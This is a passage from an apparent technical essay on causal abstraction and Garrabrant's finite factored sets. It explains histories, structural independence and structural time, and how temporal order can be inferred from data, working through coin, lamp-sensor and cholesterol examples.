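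| Fault in the wrong version | Interchange accuracy | CAE without the leftover check | CAE with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ignored resource changes the number of prey | missed | missed | detected |
| A hidden backup path can produce the output | missed | missed | detected |
| The intermediate step is wrong but the output is right | missed | detected | detected |
| The coarse model adds a causal link that doesn't exist | detected | detected | detected |
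| The rule is wrong only for states that never arise naturally | detected | detected | detected |
| The coarse model leaves out a real causal link | missed | detected | detected |

No measure that works without interventions detected every fault it applied to. For most systems, CAE needed about 30 sampled interventions to detect a wrong version nearly every time, although the gas needed more. The number needed depends mainly on how rarely the error appears. Méloux and colleagues tested this with small neural networks that rank between 2 and 15 numbers, and with a coarse model that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest. A 95% chance of detection required about 2.5 interventions per number in the list.

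These results support testing coarse models by intervention, but they provide less evidence for particular choices within that method. Only two of the ten systems, a logic circuit and a gene network, have leftover variables, so the evidence for checking such variables comes mostly from the small models, which Méloux and colleagues designed to contain such faults. For the gas, the predators and prey, and a model of magnetism, the detailed simulation already computes the aggregate quantities, and τ just copies them. All ten systems have constructive abstractions, so the test doesn't cover overlapping variables such as the two pixel counts.

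Averaging can also hide a rare failure. Suppose an experimenter sets both group totals in the election with the veto, with all nine combinations equally likely. The coarse model that ignores the veto disagrees with the detailed model only when both tenants and exactly one homeowner, voter 2, vote yes. If the experimenter picks the homeowner at random, the average error is 1/9 × 1/2, or about 0.06, which is below the 0.10 that Méloux and colleagues allow for a correct abstraction. Some earlier measures use the worst case instead of the average, and would give this coarse model the maximum error of 1.

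CAE also takes the map as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could pass the test, so a low error does not show that the coarse variables are sensible. Rubenstein and colleagues likewise offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. In the election example, someone has to propose grouping voters by home ownership before any of these measures can assess the grouping.

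## Coin flips, sums and averages in a factored space model

An abstraction keeps individual voters and group totals in separate models, so a claim that mentions both can't be stated in either one. Garrabrant and colleagues fit all levels into one factored space model. Such a model starts with the set of possible outcomes, rather than with a list of variables as a causal graph does, and any function of the outcome counts as a variable. The sum of two coin flips is therefore a variable even if the modeller never listed it.

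Garrabrant set out the first version of the theory in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). He objected that causal search takes the division of the world into variables for granted, although that division can be wrong, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom. One remedy is to consider every variable that the outcomes allow, but many of those variables are functions of one another, and causal graphs fail in that case.

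### Outcomes as combinations of factors

A factored space is a set of outcomes written as a product, Ω = Ω₁ × … × Ωₙ. Each Ωᵢ is a factor with finitely many values, and every combination of factor values is a possible outcome. For the noisy reading of two coins, the factors are the first coin X, the second coin Y and the noise N. The sum is S = X + Y and the reading is Z = S + N.

| X | Y | N | S | Z |
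|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Five variables with these ranges have 96 joint settings, but only the eight in the table are possible. This was a problem in the earlier frameworks. In a factored space model, only the factors have to satisfy Woodward's independent fixability, and they do so by construction.

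V is derived from U if V = f(U) for some function f. The sum S = X + Y is derived from the pair (X, Y). The first coin, X, is also derived from the pair (S, Y), because X = S − Y, so derivation alone doesn't order the variables.

A probability distribution fits the space, or factorizes over it, if the factors are independent:

P(x, y, n) = P(x) × P(y) × P(n)

The coins can have any bias, because the model fixes which outcomes exist and how they break down into factors, but not the factors' probabilities.

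The modeller has to choose the factors, because the same set of outcomes can be factored in several ways. Let K be 1 if the two coins match and 0 if they don't. Each combination of values of X, K and N corresponds to exactly one outcome, so these three variables could also serve as the factors. Y would then be a derived variable, determined by X and K. Garrabrant counts 1,681 factorizations of a set of eight outcomes.

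### The history of a variable

The history of a variable, written H(V), is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. In the coin example:

- H(X) = {X}
- H(Y) = {Y}
- H(S) = {X, Y}
- H(Z) = {X, Y, N}

Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factor. The coins are structurally independent of each other, and so are the sum and the noise. The sum and its noisy reading are not, because both depend on the coins.

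Conditioning makes histories harder to define. If we ignore the noise and learn that the coins match, only the outcomes 00 and 11 remain. The factor X alone still determines the first coin, and the factor Y alone still determines the second. If a history only had to determine its variable, the two histories would be {X} and {Y}, and the coins would count as independent even though each now determines the other. The first coin would also have no single smallest set, because Y now determines it just as well as X does.

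Garrabrant and colleagues therefore add a condition called disintegration. Let E be the event that we have learned, and let J be a set of factors. E_J is the set of value combinations that the factors in J take somewhere in E, and E_rest is the same for the remaining factors. The definitions are then:

- Disintegration: J disintegrates E if E = E_J × E_rest.
- Generation: J generates V given E if J disintegrates E and, within E, V is a function of the factors in J.
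- History: H(V | E) is the smallest J that generates V given E.

When E is the event that the coins match, E_X and E_Y are both {0, 1}. Their product has four outcomes, but E has only two, so {X} doesn't disintegrate E. Only the empty set and {X, Y} do. The history of each coin given E is therefore {X, Y}, and the model correctly represents the coins as dependent.

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025) explains why we should require E to be a product. If the factors in J are independent of the rest given E, and every outcome has positive probability, then every combination of values that E allows for J must be compatible with every combination it allows for the rest, so E must be a product. Conversely, if E is a product, conditioning on it leaves the factors in J independent of the others, whatever probabilities they started with.

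A smallest generating set always exists, which Garrabrant proves by mixing outcomes. To mix two outcomes s and t in E on J, he takes the values of the factors in J from s and all other values from t. He calls this operation a chimera function. J generates V given E exactly when every such mixture stays in E and has the same value of V as s.

Suppose that J and J′ both generate V. Mixing s and t on J′, then mixing the result with t on J, gives an outcome with the values of s for the factors in both sets and the values of t everywhere else. Neither step leaves E or changes V, so the overlap of J and J′ also generates V. Taking the overlap of all the generating sets in this way gives the smallest one.

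### Both independences in one model

Conditional structural independence applies the same test at each value of the variable we condition on. A and B are structurally independent given C if

H(A | C = c) ∩ H(B | C = c) = ∅ for every value c.

Here are the histories for the coins under several conditions.

| Variable | Nothing known | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 | X = 0 and Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
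| X | {X} | ∅ | {X, Y} | ∅ | ∅ |
| Y | {Y} | ∅ | {X, Y} | ∅ | ∅ |
| S | {X, Y} | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| Z | {X, Y, N} | {N} | {N} | {N} | {N} |

If S is 0, both coins must show tails, so their histories are empty. If S is 1, the coins can be 01 or 10. As with matching coins, neither coin can vary without the other, so each has the history {X, Y}. The reading Z equals the known sum plus the noise, so its history is {N} whatever the sum is.

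Z is structurally independent of both coins given the sum, since {N} is disjoint from {X, Y} and from the empty set. Z is also structurally independent of the sum given both coins, because the history of S is then empty. Without conditioning on anything, Z depends on the coins and their sum. These three facts follow from one short table here, though no causal graph could represent them all together.

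The same calculation applies to the election in which the tenants vote after hearing how many homeowners voted yes. The two homeowners' votes replace the coins, and a tenant's vote is a function of the homeowners' total and the tenant's own reluctance. Given the total, the tenant's vote has only the reluctance in its history, so it is independent of voter 1's vote.

Structural independence also accounts for the independences that D-separation did not. In the example of the card labelled with two digits, we take the digits as the factors and the label as the pair of them. The digits have disjoint histories, and both histories are empty given the label, so the digits are independent whether or not we know the label.

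Histories also distinguish the two versions of the witness example. Given the sum and the first coin, the second coin has an empty history, so it is independent of the witness's report. If the larger value replaces the sum, and both the larger value and the first coin are 1, the second coin's history is {Y}, which overlaps with the report's history.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that A and B are structurally independent given C, a condition on their histories, if and only if they are independent given C in every probability distribution that factorizes over the space.

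One direction is soundness, which means that any independence we infer from the histories holds. Let E be the event that C = c. The history of A disintegrates E, so the factors in that history are independent of all the others given E. A depends only on the factors in its history, and B depends only on factors outside it, so A and B are independent given E.

The converse is completeness. If the histories overlap for some value c, at least one choice of probabilities for the factors makes A and B dependent. In the strong form of the theorem, every choice does except for a set of measure zero, as in the result of Spirtes and colleagues for linear causal graphs.

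The match variable K illustrates an exception. Let p be the probability that the first coin shows heads and q the probability that the second does. Then

P(X = 1, K = 1) − P(X = 1) × P(K = 1) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

X and K are independent only if this is zero, which happens when the first coin always lands the same way or the second coin is exactly fair. Otherwise X and K are dependent, as their histories {X} and {X, Y} imply. For example, if q is 0.6, the coins match 60% of the time when the first shows heads and 40% when it shows tails.

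### Why the proof uses polynomials

The difference above is a polynomial in the factor probabilities, and the same is true for any variables on a factored space. Write p₀ and p₁ for the probabilities that the first coin shows tails and heads, q₀ and q₁ for the second coin, and n₀ and n₁ for the noise. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes. For S = 1, that sum is

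p₀q₁n₀ + p₀q₁n₁ + p₁q₀n₀ + p₁q₀n₁ = (p₀q₁ + p₁q₀)(n₀ + n₁).

Neither bracket can be factored further. The coins share one bracket and the noise has its own, which matches the sets that disintegrate S = 1. For S = 0, the polynomial is p₀ × q₀ × (n₀ + n₁), and each factor of the space has its own piece. Garrabrant proves that each irreducible piece of the polynomial always belongs to one block of factors, and that the blocks are the smallest non-empty sets that disintegrate the event.

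Completeness follows from this. If A and B are independent given E in every factorizing distribution, then for all values a and b,

P(E) × P(a, b, E) = P(a, E) × P(b, E).

Since this holds for all probabilities, the two sides must be the same polynomial. The two probabilities for each coin must sum to 1, but this restriction doesn't matter because scaling them would multiply both sides by the same amount. Polynomials split into irreducible factors in only one way, just as whole numbers split into primes. Every irreducible factor of P(E) must therefore appear in P(a, E) or in P(b, E).

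If a block's piece appears in P(a, E), then within E that block makes no difference to whether A equals a. Suppose a block belonged to the histories of both A and B. It would make a difference to whether A equals some value a, and to whether B equals some value b. For this a and b, its piece would appear in neither P(a, E) nor P(b, E), which is impossible. So the histories can't overlap.

The strong form holds because a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. Subtracting the right side of the equation from the left gives a polynomial in the factor probabilities, such as p(1 − p)(2q − 1). A finite space has only finitely many ways to group its outcomes into variables, so for almost every choice of probabilities, the histories correctly identify which independences hold among all the variables that can be defined on the space.

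### Intersection and composition

The proof that no graph fits the coins relied on the intersection axiom, which every graph satisfies. Structural independence can violate this axiom, as the histories of Z, the coins and their sum show.

Composition is a different rule, under which A is independent of B and C together if it is independent of each separately. Structural independence does satisfy composition, because the history of the pair (B, C) is the union of the histories of B and C. If A's history is disjoint from both histories, it is disjoint from their union.

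| Rule | d-separation | Structural independence | Independence in one distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | always holds | can fail | can fail |
| Composition | always holds | always holds | can fail |

Giving up the intersection axiom lets the model include deterministic relations. Garrabrant proves that a variable is structurally independent of itself given another variable exactly when the other variable determines it. For instance, the sum is independent of itself given both coins, because its history is then empty. The model therefore represents a deterministic relation as an independence, without a special mark or constraint.

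But keeping composition excludes some distributions, and fair coins are the simplest case. When both coins are fair, X is independent of Y and of K, although Y and K together determine X. If a factored space matched all of these independences, then by composition X would be structurally independent of the pair (Y, K), so their histories would be disjoint. But the history of the pair contains the history of X, because the pair determines X. The history of X would therefore be empty and X would be constant, which it isn't. So no factored space is a perfect map of X, Y and K when the coins are fair.

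The model of X, Y, S and Z fits fair coins, and a problem arises only when we also ask whether the coins match. An exact 50% chance is a natural assumption for real coins, which are close to fair because their two sides are nearly the same shape, even though it is rare in measure-theoretic terms. Garrabrant calls the uniform distribution on four outcomes a major obstacle to one use he had in mind, which was inferring the causal order of mathematical statements from the probabilities a reasoner assigns them.

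### Turning a causal graph into a factored space

A factored space model can express everything a causal graph can, because Garrabrant and colleagues give a method for turning any graph into a factored space. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values that its parents can take. Each factor holds the value the variable would have if its parents had those values.

Take the lamp, which is lit half the time, and its light sensor. The graph is L → D, where L is 1 if the lamp is lit and D is 1 if the sensor reports light. The lamp has no parents, so it needs one factor. The sensor needs two:

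- D₀, the report it would give if the lamp were dark, which is 1 with probability 0.1
- D₁, the report it would give if the lamp were lit, which is 1 with probability 0.9

The actual report D equals D₀ if the lamp is dark and D₁ if it is lit. The three factors each take two values, so the space has eight outcomes.

| L | D₀ | D₁ | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.405 |
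| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |

When the lamp is lit, the sensor reports light with probability (0.405 + 0.045)/0.5 = 0.9, as it should. The history of the lamp is {L} and the history of the report is {L, D₀, D₁}. These histories overlap, so the lamp and the report are dependent. Once we know that the lamp is lit, the history of the report shrinks to {D₁}.

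The recipe treats D₀ and D₁ as independent, but no observation could confirm that, because the lamp is never lit and dark at once. If some sensors are stuck and always report light, the two hypothetical reports agree more often than the table implies. The table would still give the right probabilities for the lamp and the actual report.

For the variables in the original graph, structural independence in the new space is equivalent to d-separation, so the classical theorem that d-separation is sound and complete is a special case of the theorem about factored spaces. The new space also covers functions of the original variables, such as whether lamp and sensor agree, which the graph alone doesn't.

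The drawback is that the model gets large. For the lawn with slippery steps, rain and the sprinkler need one factor each, wet ground needs four, and the steps need two. That makes eight factors and 256 outcomes. A two-valued variable with ten two-valued parents needs 1,024 factors of its own.

A modeller who knows the equations can use fewer factors. Mayer takes the independent background inputs of a structural causal model as the factors, so every variable in the model is a function on the resulting space. The original lawn then needs only two factors, one for the weather and one for the timer. He describes structural independence as the counterpart of d-separation that structural causal models had lacked.

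### Earlier and later

Histories also give an order, which Garrabrant and colleagues call structural time. A is structurally before B if

H(A) ⊆ H(B),

and strictly before B if the history of B also contains something more. In the coin example, each coin is strictly before the sum, and the sum is strictly before its noisy reading. The two coins are not ordered, because neither history contains the other.

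When the space is built from a causal graph by the recipe above, structural time corresponds to ancestry, so the lamp is strictly before the sensor's report. Mayer notes that d-separation and ancestry together determine the whole graph, since d-separation determines which variables are linked and ancestry gives the direction of each arrow.

Structural time can also be defined without mentioning factors. Garrabrant proves that A is before B exactly when everything structurally independent of B is also structurally independent of A. For example, the second coin is independent of the first coin but not of the sum, so the sum can't be before the first coin. This order can differ from chronological order. If somebody writes down the first coin's result a week after the sum was announced, the written copy has the history {X}, so it is still strictly before the sum in structural time.

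The title of the 2024 paper describes it as a step towards causality between levels of abstraction, so the order of detailed and coarse descriptions in structural time matters here. A coarser variable can never come strictly after a finer one, since anything that fixes the finer one also fixes the coarser one. Often it doesn't come strictly before the finer one either. Changing any number in a list changes the average, so the average has every entry in its history, as the full list does. The two therefore rank equally in structural time, even though the average contains less detail.

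A sum, by contrast, is strictly later in structural time than each of its parts. But the first coin does not cause the sum, and a patient's LDL does not cause his total cholesterol, because LDL is part of the total. The histories of a part and its sum have the same form as those of a real cause and effect, such as the lamp and the sensor's report, so structural time does not distinguish being part of something from causing it.

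The same limit is clearer in the lawn example. "The ground is wet" and "it rained or the sprinkler ran" are the same function of the two factors, so they have the same history and the same place in the order, although only wet ground is an effect. The modeller can separate them by adding a factor for whether a tarpaulin covers the lawn. The history of wet ground then includes the tarpaulin, while the history of "it rained or the sprinkler ran" does not change. But to add that factor, the modeller must already know that something could break the relation between the original factors and wet ground, but not their relation to "it rained or the sprinkler ran". The theory as proposed has no operation for intervening on a variable to reveal this.

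It also doesn't help settle Kim's dispute about mental causes. Let Anna's brain state be a factor with three values, two of which amount to deciding to raise her arm. A second factor, a ten-sided die, stands for everything else that affects her arm. If she decides to raise her arm, it rises unless the die shows 10. If she doesn't, it rises only if the die shows 1.

Given her decision, the arm's movement has only the die in its history, and given the brain state, the decision has an empty history. The model therefore satisfies both independences, which no causal graph could do. But the decision and the brain state have the same history, and both come strictly before the arm's movement. A defender of Kim and a non-reductive physicalist could therefore both accept the model and still disagree about whether the decision or the brain state moved the arm.

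Conditioning can change the order. The noisy reading Z is strictly later than the first coin, but given that the sum is 1, Z has history {N} and the first coin has history {X, Y}, so neither comes first. Garrabrant defines this conditional version of time and suggests that it might help where time seems to run in different directions at different levels of description, though he says it isn't clear whether the notion has any philosophical importance.

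### Images, gases and systems that model themselves

Garrabrant and colleagues have in mind data such as the pixels of an image, where the causes are things like the positions of objects. Suppose an image shows a black ball against a grey background of varying brightness. The factors are the position of the ball and the brightness of the background. The image depends on both, but anyone who sees it can tell where the ball is, so the position is a function of the pixels. The position also comes strictly before the image in structural time, which is the right order because it helps to produce the image. The order between the levels is informative here because the coarser variable, the position, drops the brightness factor entirely, whereas an average does not drop an entire factor.

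But the modeller supplied the position as a factor. Someone who starts with raw pixels has to find a useful factorization first, and there are far too many to try them all. An image of just five black-or-white pixels has 32 possible states, so its state space is a set of 32 elements. Garrabrant's table of factorizations stops at 25 elements, and it gives about 4.5 × 10²¹ factorizations for a set of 24.

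The temperature of a gas is their other example of a variable at a higher level. If the factors are the velocities of the molecules, the temperature has all of them in its history and is level with the complete list of velocities. The choice of factors matters, though. Suppose the factors are instead the velocities and positions at the start of an experiment, and the molecules of an idealised gas then collide without losing energy. An hour later, each molecule's velocity depends on where the molecules started as well as on how fast they were moving. The temperature still depends only on the starting velocities. It is then strictly before the detailed state of the gas at the same moment. (Real velocities vary continuously, which takes the example beyond the finite theory.)

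Garrabrant suggests that a summary is a good abstraction if, given the summary, the details are independent of whatever the user cares about. In the simplified cholesterol model of Xia and Bareinboim, with LDL, HDL and chance as the factors, LDL minus HDL meets this condition but the total does not. Given a total of 1, the history of heart disease still includes LDL and HDL. Given a difference of 0, it includes only chance, and a difference of 1 or −1 determines both LDL and HDL.

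The most ambitious suggestion concerns systems that contain models of themselves or of their own effects. When a person considers the effects of a decision before making it, those effects seem to come both before and after the decision, so a causal graph would need a cycle. Garrabrant proposes treating the person's model of the effects as a coarser version of the effects themselves.

A car journey can show how this might work. The trip takes 30 minutes, or 60 if there are roadworks. The driver takes a scenic route, which adds 10 minutes, only if she is in the mood for it and there are no roadworks. Heavy traffic adds another 10. Before choosing a route, she knows whether the trip will take at least an hour.

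| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Whether the trip takes at least an hour | {roadworks} |
| Her choice of route | {roadworks, mood} |
| The exact length of the trip | {roadworks, mood, traffic} |

What she knows is a function of the exact length, because the trip can't take more than 50 minutes without roadworks. But what she knows comes strictly before her choice, which comes strictly before the exact length, so the apparent loop is gone. This depends on her foreseeing only a feature of the trip that her choice can't affect. If she also foresaw whether she would take the scenic route, her mood would be in the history of what she knew.

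It also depends on the driver being right. When Daniel Filan interviewed Garrabrant on episode 9 of the AXRP podcast (2021), Filan objected that guesses can be wrong, so a person's model of something is not really a deterministic function of it, and Garrabrant agreed. If the driver relies on a traffic app that is sometimes mistaken, her estimate has the app's error in its history and is no longer a coarse version of the trip's length.

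Garrabrant presented his ideas about agents as speculation and warned that some of them would probably lead nowhere. The 2024 paper again mentions self-referencing systems, along with the intentional stance, which means explaining a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. It also mentions interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, but does not develop this application. In a neural network, a concept might be a function of many individual activations.

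## Inferring order in time from two dependent bits

In the factored spaces so far, the modeller chose the factors, and that choice determined the order of the variables. Garrabrant also wants to infer the order from data. His main example has two variables, X and Y, each 0 or 1. If they are dependent, the graphs X → Y and Y → X fit the data equally well, so a search based on d-separation can't choose between them. Garrabrant argues that we can sometimes settle the order by asking a further question about the same data.

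### A sensor that errs equally often in light and dark

Let X be 1 if a lamp is lit, which happens 30% of the time, and let Y be 1 if a light sensor reports light. The sensor is wrong 20% of the time, whether the lamp is lit or dark. Let Z be 1 when the sensor is wrong. Then Y = X xor Z, which is 1 if X and Z differ and 0 if they are the same.

| X (lamp) | Y (report) | Z (error) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
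| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |

A researcher who records only X and Y can reproduce the table with a model in either direction. In X → Y, the lamp is lit with probability 0.3, and the sensor reports light with probability 0.8 if the lamp is lit and 0.2 if it is dark. In Y → X, the sensor reports light with probability 0.38, and the lamp is lit with probability 0.63 if the sensor reports light and 0.10 if it reports darkness.

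But Z only records whether X and Y disagree, so the researcher can compute it without measuring anything new. The three pairs then compare as follows:

| Pair | Probability that both are 1 | Product of the separate probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Z | 0.06 | 0.06 | independent |
| X, Y | 0.24 | 0.114 | dependent |
| Y, Z | 0.14 | 0.076 | dependent |

Whether the sensor errs is independent of the lamp's state but not of the sensor's report. The sensor is wrong 20% of the time whether the lamp is on or off, but 37% of its reports of light are wrong, compared with 10% of its reports of darkness. Garrabrant concludes from this difference that the lamp's state comes before the report.

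### The proof

The history of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X. As with structural time, X is strictly before Y if H(Y) contains all of H(X) and at least one other factor. The proof assumes that X and Z are structurally independent and that Z is not constant.

1. Since X and Z are structurally independent, H(X) and H(Z) share no factor. Since Z varies, H(Z) is not empty.
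2. Y and Z together determine X, because X = Y xor Z. So every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(Z). None is in H(Z), so H(X) lies inside H(Y).
3. X and Y together determine Z. By the same reasoning, H(Z) lies inside H(Y).
4. H(Z) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X), so H(Y) is strictly larger than H(X).

X is therefore strictly before Y. Because the lamp also varies, we can exchange X and Z in the argument to show that the error Z is also strictly before the report Y.

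The proof doesn't assume that X and Z are themselves the factors. Garrabrant considers every factored space with a function from its outcomes to the four observed ones, so a model can include any finite number of hidden factors. The order has to be the same in all the models that fit a list of independences and dependences, which he calls an orthogonality database. ("Orthogonality" is the 2021 paper's word for structural independence.)

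Garrabrant's second example extends the order to a third variable. Suppose a clerk copies the sensor's report into a log, sometimes wrongly. Given the report, the log entry is independent of the lamp and of the sensor's error, though it depends on each when the report is unknown. A search for a causal graph of lamp, report and log would return lamp – report – log without arrowheads, whereas his argument gives the order lamp, report, log.

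The new step uses the fact that, once we know the report, the lamp and the error determine each other. Each then has all of H(Y) as its history, so the log entry must be a function of the report and factors outside H(Y). For at least one setting of those outside factors, changing the report must change the log entry, because otherwise the entry would be independent of the lamp. Every factor that can change the report can therefore change the log entry, so the log entry's history contains the report's. It also contains at least one other factor, because the report alone doesn't determine the log entry.

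Garrabrant shows that some factored space fits these facts by using a third factor with three values: write 0, write 1, or copy the report. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 outcomes, but only eight combinations of lamp, report and log are observable. When the log agrees with the report, nobody can tell whether the clerk copied the report or wrote that value regardless of it.

### Whether causal graphs could do the same

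In the slides for a talk on the theory, *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant calls Pearl's approach "cheating", because the phrase "given a collection of variables" hides much of the work. Someone given only X and Y would find that they are not independent, and would not think to ask whether X is independent of X xor Y.

However, causal graphs can handle the question if we include all three variables. PC then finds that X and Z are independent and returns X → Y ← Z, a perfect map of the three. The two-bit example therefore shows the value of considering derived variables more than it shows a weakness of graphs. The weakness appears when we add every variable that can be defined on the outcomes, because many of those variables determine one another.

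Garrabrant's conclusion also differs somewhat from a causal arrow. In online discussion, readers asked whether a hidden common cause could be responsible, as a house fire can cause both smoke and screams. A graph search that allows hidden causes would establish only that the report affects neither the lamp nor the error. The factored space argument rules out more, because every factor that influences the lamp must also influence the report. With an ordinary common cause, the lamp would usually have some noise of its own that didn't reach the sensor.

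But one kind of common cause remains possible. Suppose the sensor is wired to the lamp's switch, and the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on. The probabilities are the same as before, and the lamp still counts as earlier than the report. Yet unscrewing the bulb would not change the sensor's reports.

Garrabrant accepts that his theory doesn't make this distinction. In the AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan asked him why Pearl's graphs can't include abstract versions of variables. Garrabrant replied that his deepest disagreement with Pearl may be over whether variables are real. He sees "nothing real about the variables beyond their information content", so if two variables are exact copies, it makes no sense to ask which one a third variable responds to. This position is consistent for someone who has only the table, but an electrician who can unscrew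 the bulb has a reason to reject it.

### Choosing concepts

We can use the same inference to tell which descriptions are more basic. Garrabrant adapts an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. We could describe it by number and colour, or by number and "grue", a contrived property that here means "green and 0, or blue and 1". Either pair of properties identifies the symbol. If colour and number vary independently, and neither is evenly split, then grue depends on both. By the proof above, number and colour come before grue, so they are more basic.

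In the interview, Garrabrant suggested that this might matter for understanding neural networks. Researchers often look for concepts in individual neurons, but the neurons might be like grue, mixtures of more basic variables that nobody has identified. He did not expect to apply his mathematics directly to networks, and offered the colour example only to show that data can favour one set of concepts over another.

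In a newsletter summary of the theory, Rohin Shah points to the same gap between motivation and results. He compares the search for a factorization to deep learning, which finds useful features without anyone designing them, and notes that the theory had not yet gone beyond a few examples of causal inference.

### A lamp that is lit half the time

If the lamp is instead lit 50% of the time and the sensor's error rate stays at 20%, the probabilities for 00, 01, 10 and 11 become 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. X is still independent of Z, but now Y is too, because 20% of the sensor's reports are wrong whether it reports light or dark.

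No factored space fits both independences, just as none fits those of two fair coins and whether they match. H(Z) would have to share no factor with H(X) or H(Y). But X and Y determine Z, so H(Z) can contain only factors from those two sets. It would therefore be empty, and the sensor would always be right or always wrong.

No method can recover the order from the new table alone, because the table is symmetric. Exchanging the lamp and the report leaves every probability the same, so any rule that used only the table and put the lamp first would also have to put the report first.

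Garrabrant says that a database implies an order if the order holds in every model that fits the database. When no model fits, this is vacuously true of every order, so the database implies both that the lamp is before the report and that the report is before the lamp. As with the impossible interventions in models with constraints, we have to check that a solution exists before relying on the answer. Leaving out one of the two independences doesn't help, because a researcher who records only that X is independent of Z will conclude that the lamp came first, and one who records only that Y is independent of Z will conclude that the report did.

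If the lamp is nearly fair, the report and the error are only slightly dependent, so the dependence is hard to detect. When the lamp is lit 48% of the time, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 7,700 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting the dependence. When it is lit 30% of the time, fewer than 100 are enough.

### The assumption in place of faithfulness

The method has to assume that every independence in the data comes from histories that share no factor. Garrabrant describes this as assuming that the probabilities are in general position, meaning that they don't satisfy any special equation that would create an extra independence. Faithfulness is a similar assumption for causal graphs, but it covers only the variables in the graph. For X → Y, it requires only that the lamp and the report be dependent, which is true for both the 30% lamp and the fair one. The factored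 space assumption is stronger because it covers all the variables we can define on the outcomes, including the error, and this extra strength makes it possible to infer an order.

Shah calls the failure for fair coins "accidental" because it requires a special probability, one half. But the independence that the inference relies on also requires a special condition, that the sensor's error rate is the same in light and in darkness. The factored space given earlier for a lamp and its sensor had separate factors for what the sensor would report in each case. If the two error rates are free to differ, they will almost never be exactly equal, and the error will depend on the lamp. For example, if the sensor were wrong 15% of the time in light and 22% in darkness, none of the three pairs would be independent, and the inference could not be made.

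Readers raised a version of this objection in forum discussion. They argued that exact independence itself has measure zero among all possible distributions, so it seems arbitrary to treat one coincidence as structure and another as an accident. The reply was that models can be compared by how likely they make the observations. An exact match between the two error rates is guaranteed if the sensor has one source of error that does not depend on the lamp, and a freak coincidence if the report came first. Observing the match is therefore strong evidence for the first model, unless we already had good reason to think that model very unlikely. In a comment on Garrabrant's forum post *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano also discussed the theory in terms of causal graphs, their noise variables and generic position.

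Fair probabilities are hard to dismiss, because many physical devices are close to symmetric and someone who knows nothing about two alternatives may assign each a probability of one half. In the interview, Garrabrant said that neither his framework nor Pearl's really allows for rational probabilities. Filan found this even more worrying for a computer, which can output only countably many numbers, a set of measure zero.

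The worry about rational probabilities seems too broad, at least for two bits. The probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 are rational, and they produce no extra independence. In that example, an extra independence appears only if the lamp or the error has a probability of exactly one half, or if one of them never varies. Larger spaces have more equations that produce an extra independence when satisfied, but a rational probability is a problem only if it satisfies one of them.

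Garrabrant proposed adding symmetries to the factored space as a repair. A symmetry might exchange two factors, or the values 0 and 1 within a factor. If a model of five coins allows any two coins to be swapped, the compatible distributions are those in which the coins are independent and all have the same bias. He did not expect the theorem linking structural and statistical independence to carry over unchanged, and he didn't know how inference would work. Symmetries might let the theory describe a fair lamp, but they could not recover an order in time that the probabilities don't determine.

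He also suggests inferring order without using independences. Two factors with two values each have only two free probabilities, whereas a distribution over four outcomes has three. The lamp and sensor models therefore fill only a surface among the possible distributions, on which

P(00) × P(10) = P(01) × P(11).

For the first table, both sides equal 0.0336. Here the equation just restates that lamp and error are independent. In a larger model, the data might satisfy such an equation even if no two variables were independent, and we could still learn something about the factors from it. Garrabrant doesn't develop a method for finding such equations.

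### Changing a variable

Neither Garrabrant's 2021 paper nor the 2024 paper with his colleagues defines an operation like do(X = x) for arbitrary variables. A reader, van Merwijk, asked about a "do" operator in a March 2022 post listed in GreaterWrong's *Finite Factored Sets*, an index of forum posts. But Garrabrant told Filan that a factored set can serve as a theory of intervention, because each outcome is a list of factor values and we can imagine changing one entry and leaving the rest alone.

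The chimera function does this by mixing two outcomes. If the lamp is dark and the sensor is right, we can switch the lamp on and keep the sensor right, and the report changes to light. Derived variables update automatically. This answers a question from the forum discussion about what should happen to the pair (X, Y) when somebody intervenes on X.

Changing a variable that isn't a factor is harder. To make the sensor report light, we could switch on the lamp or introduce an error, and "set Y to 1" doesn't specify which. Like "set total cholesterol to 200", this is an ambiguous manipulation. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if its value fixes every factor in its history, so there is only one way to set it. In this model, the lamp is counterfactable but the report is not.

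Few derived variables meet this condition, so he also defines a weaker version. X is counterfactable relative to W if, given X, the factors in the history of X are structurally independent of W. How somebody brings about the value of X then makes no difference to W. The report is counterfactable relative to the clerk's log, since the clerk sees only the report, but not relative to the lamp.

| Variable to set | Variable of interest | Counterfactable relative to it? |
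|---|---|---|
| Sensor's report | Clerk's log | Yes |
| Sensor's report | Lamp | No |
| Number of heads | Noisy reading of that number | Yes |
| Number of heads | First coin | No |
| Total cholesterol, with LDL and HDL opposed | Heart disease | No |

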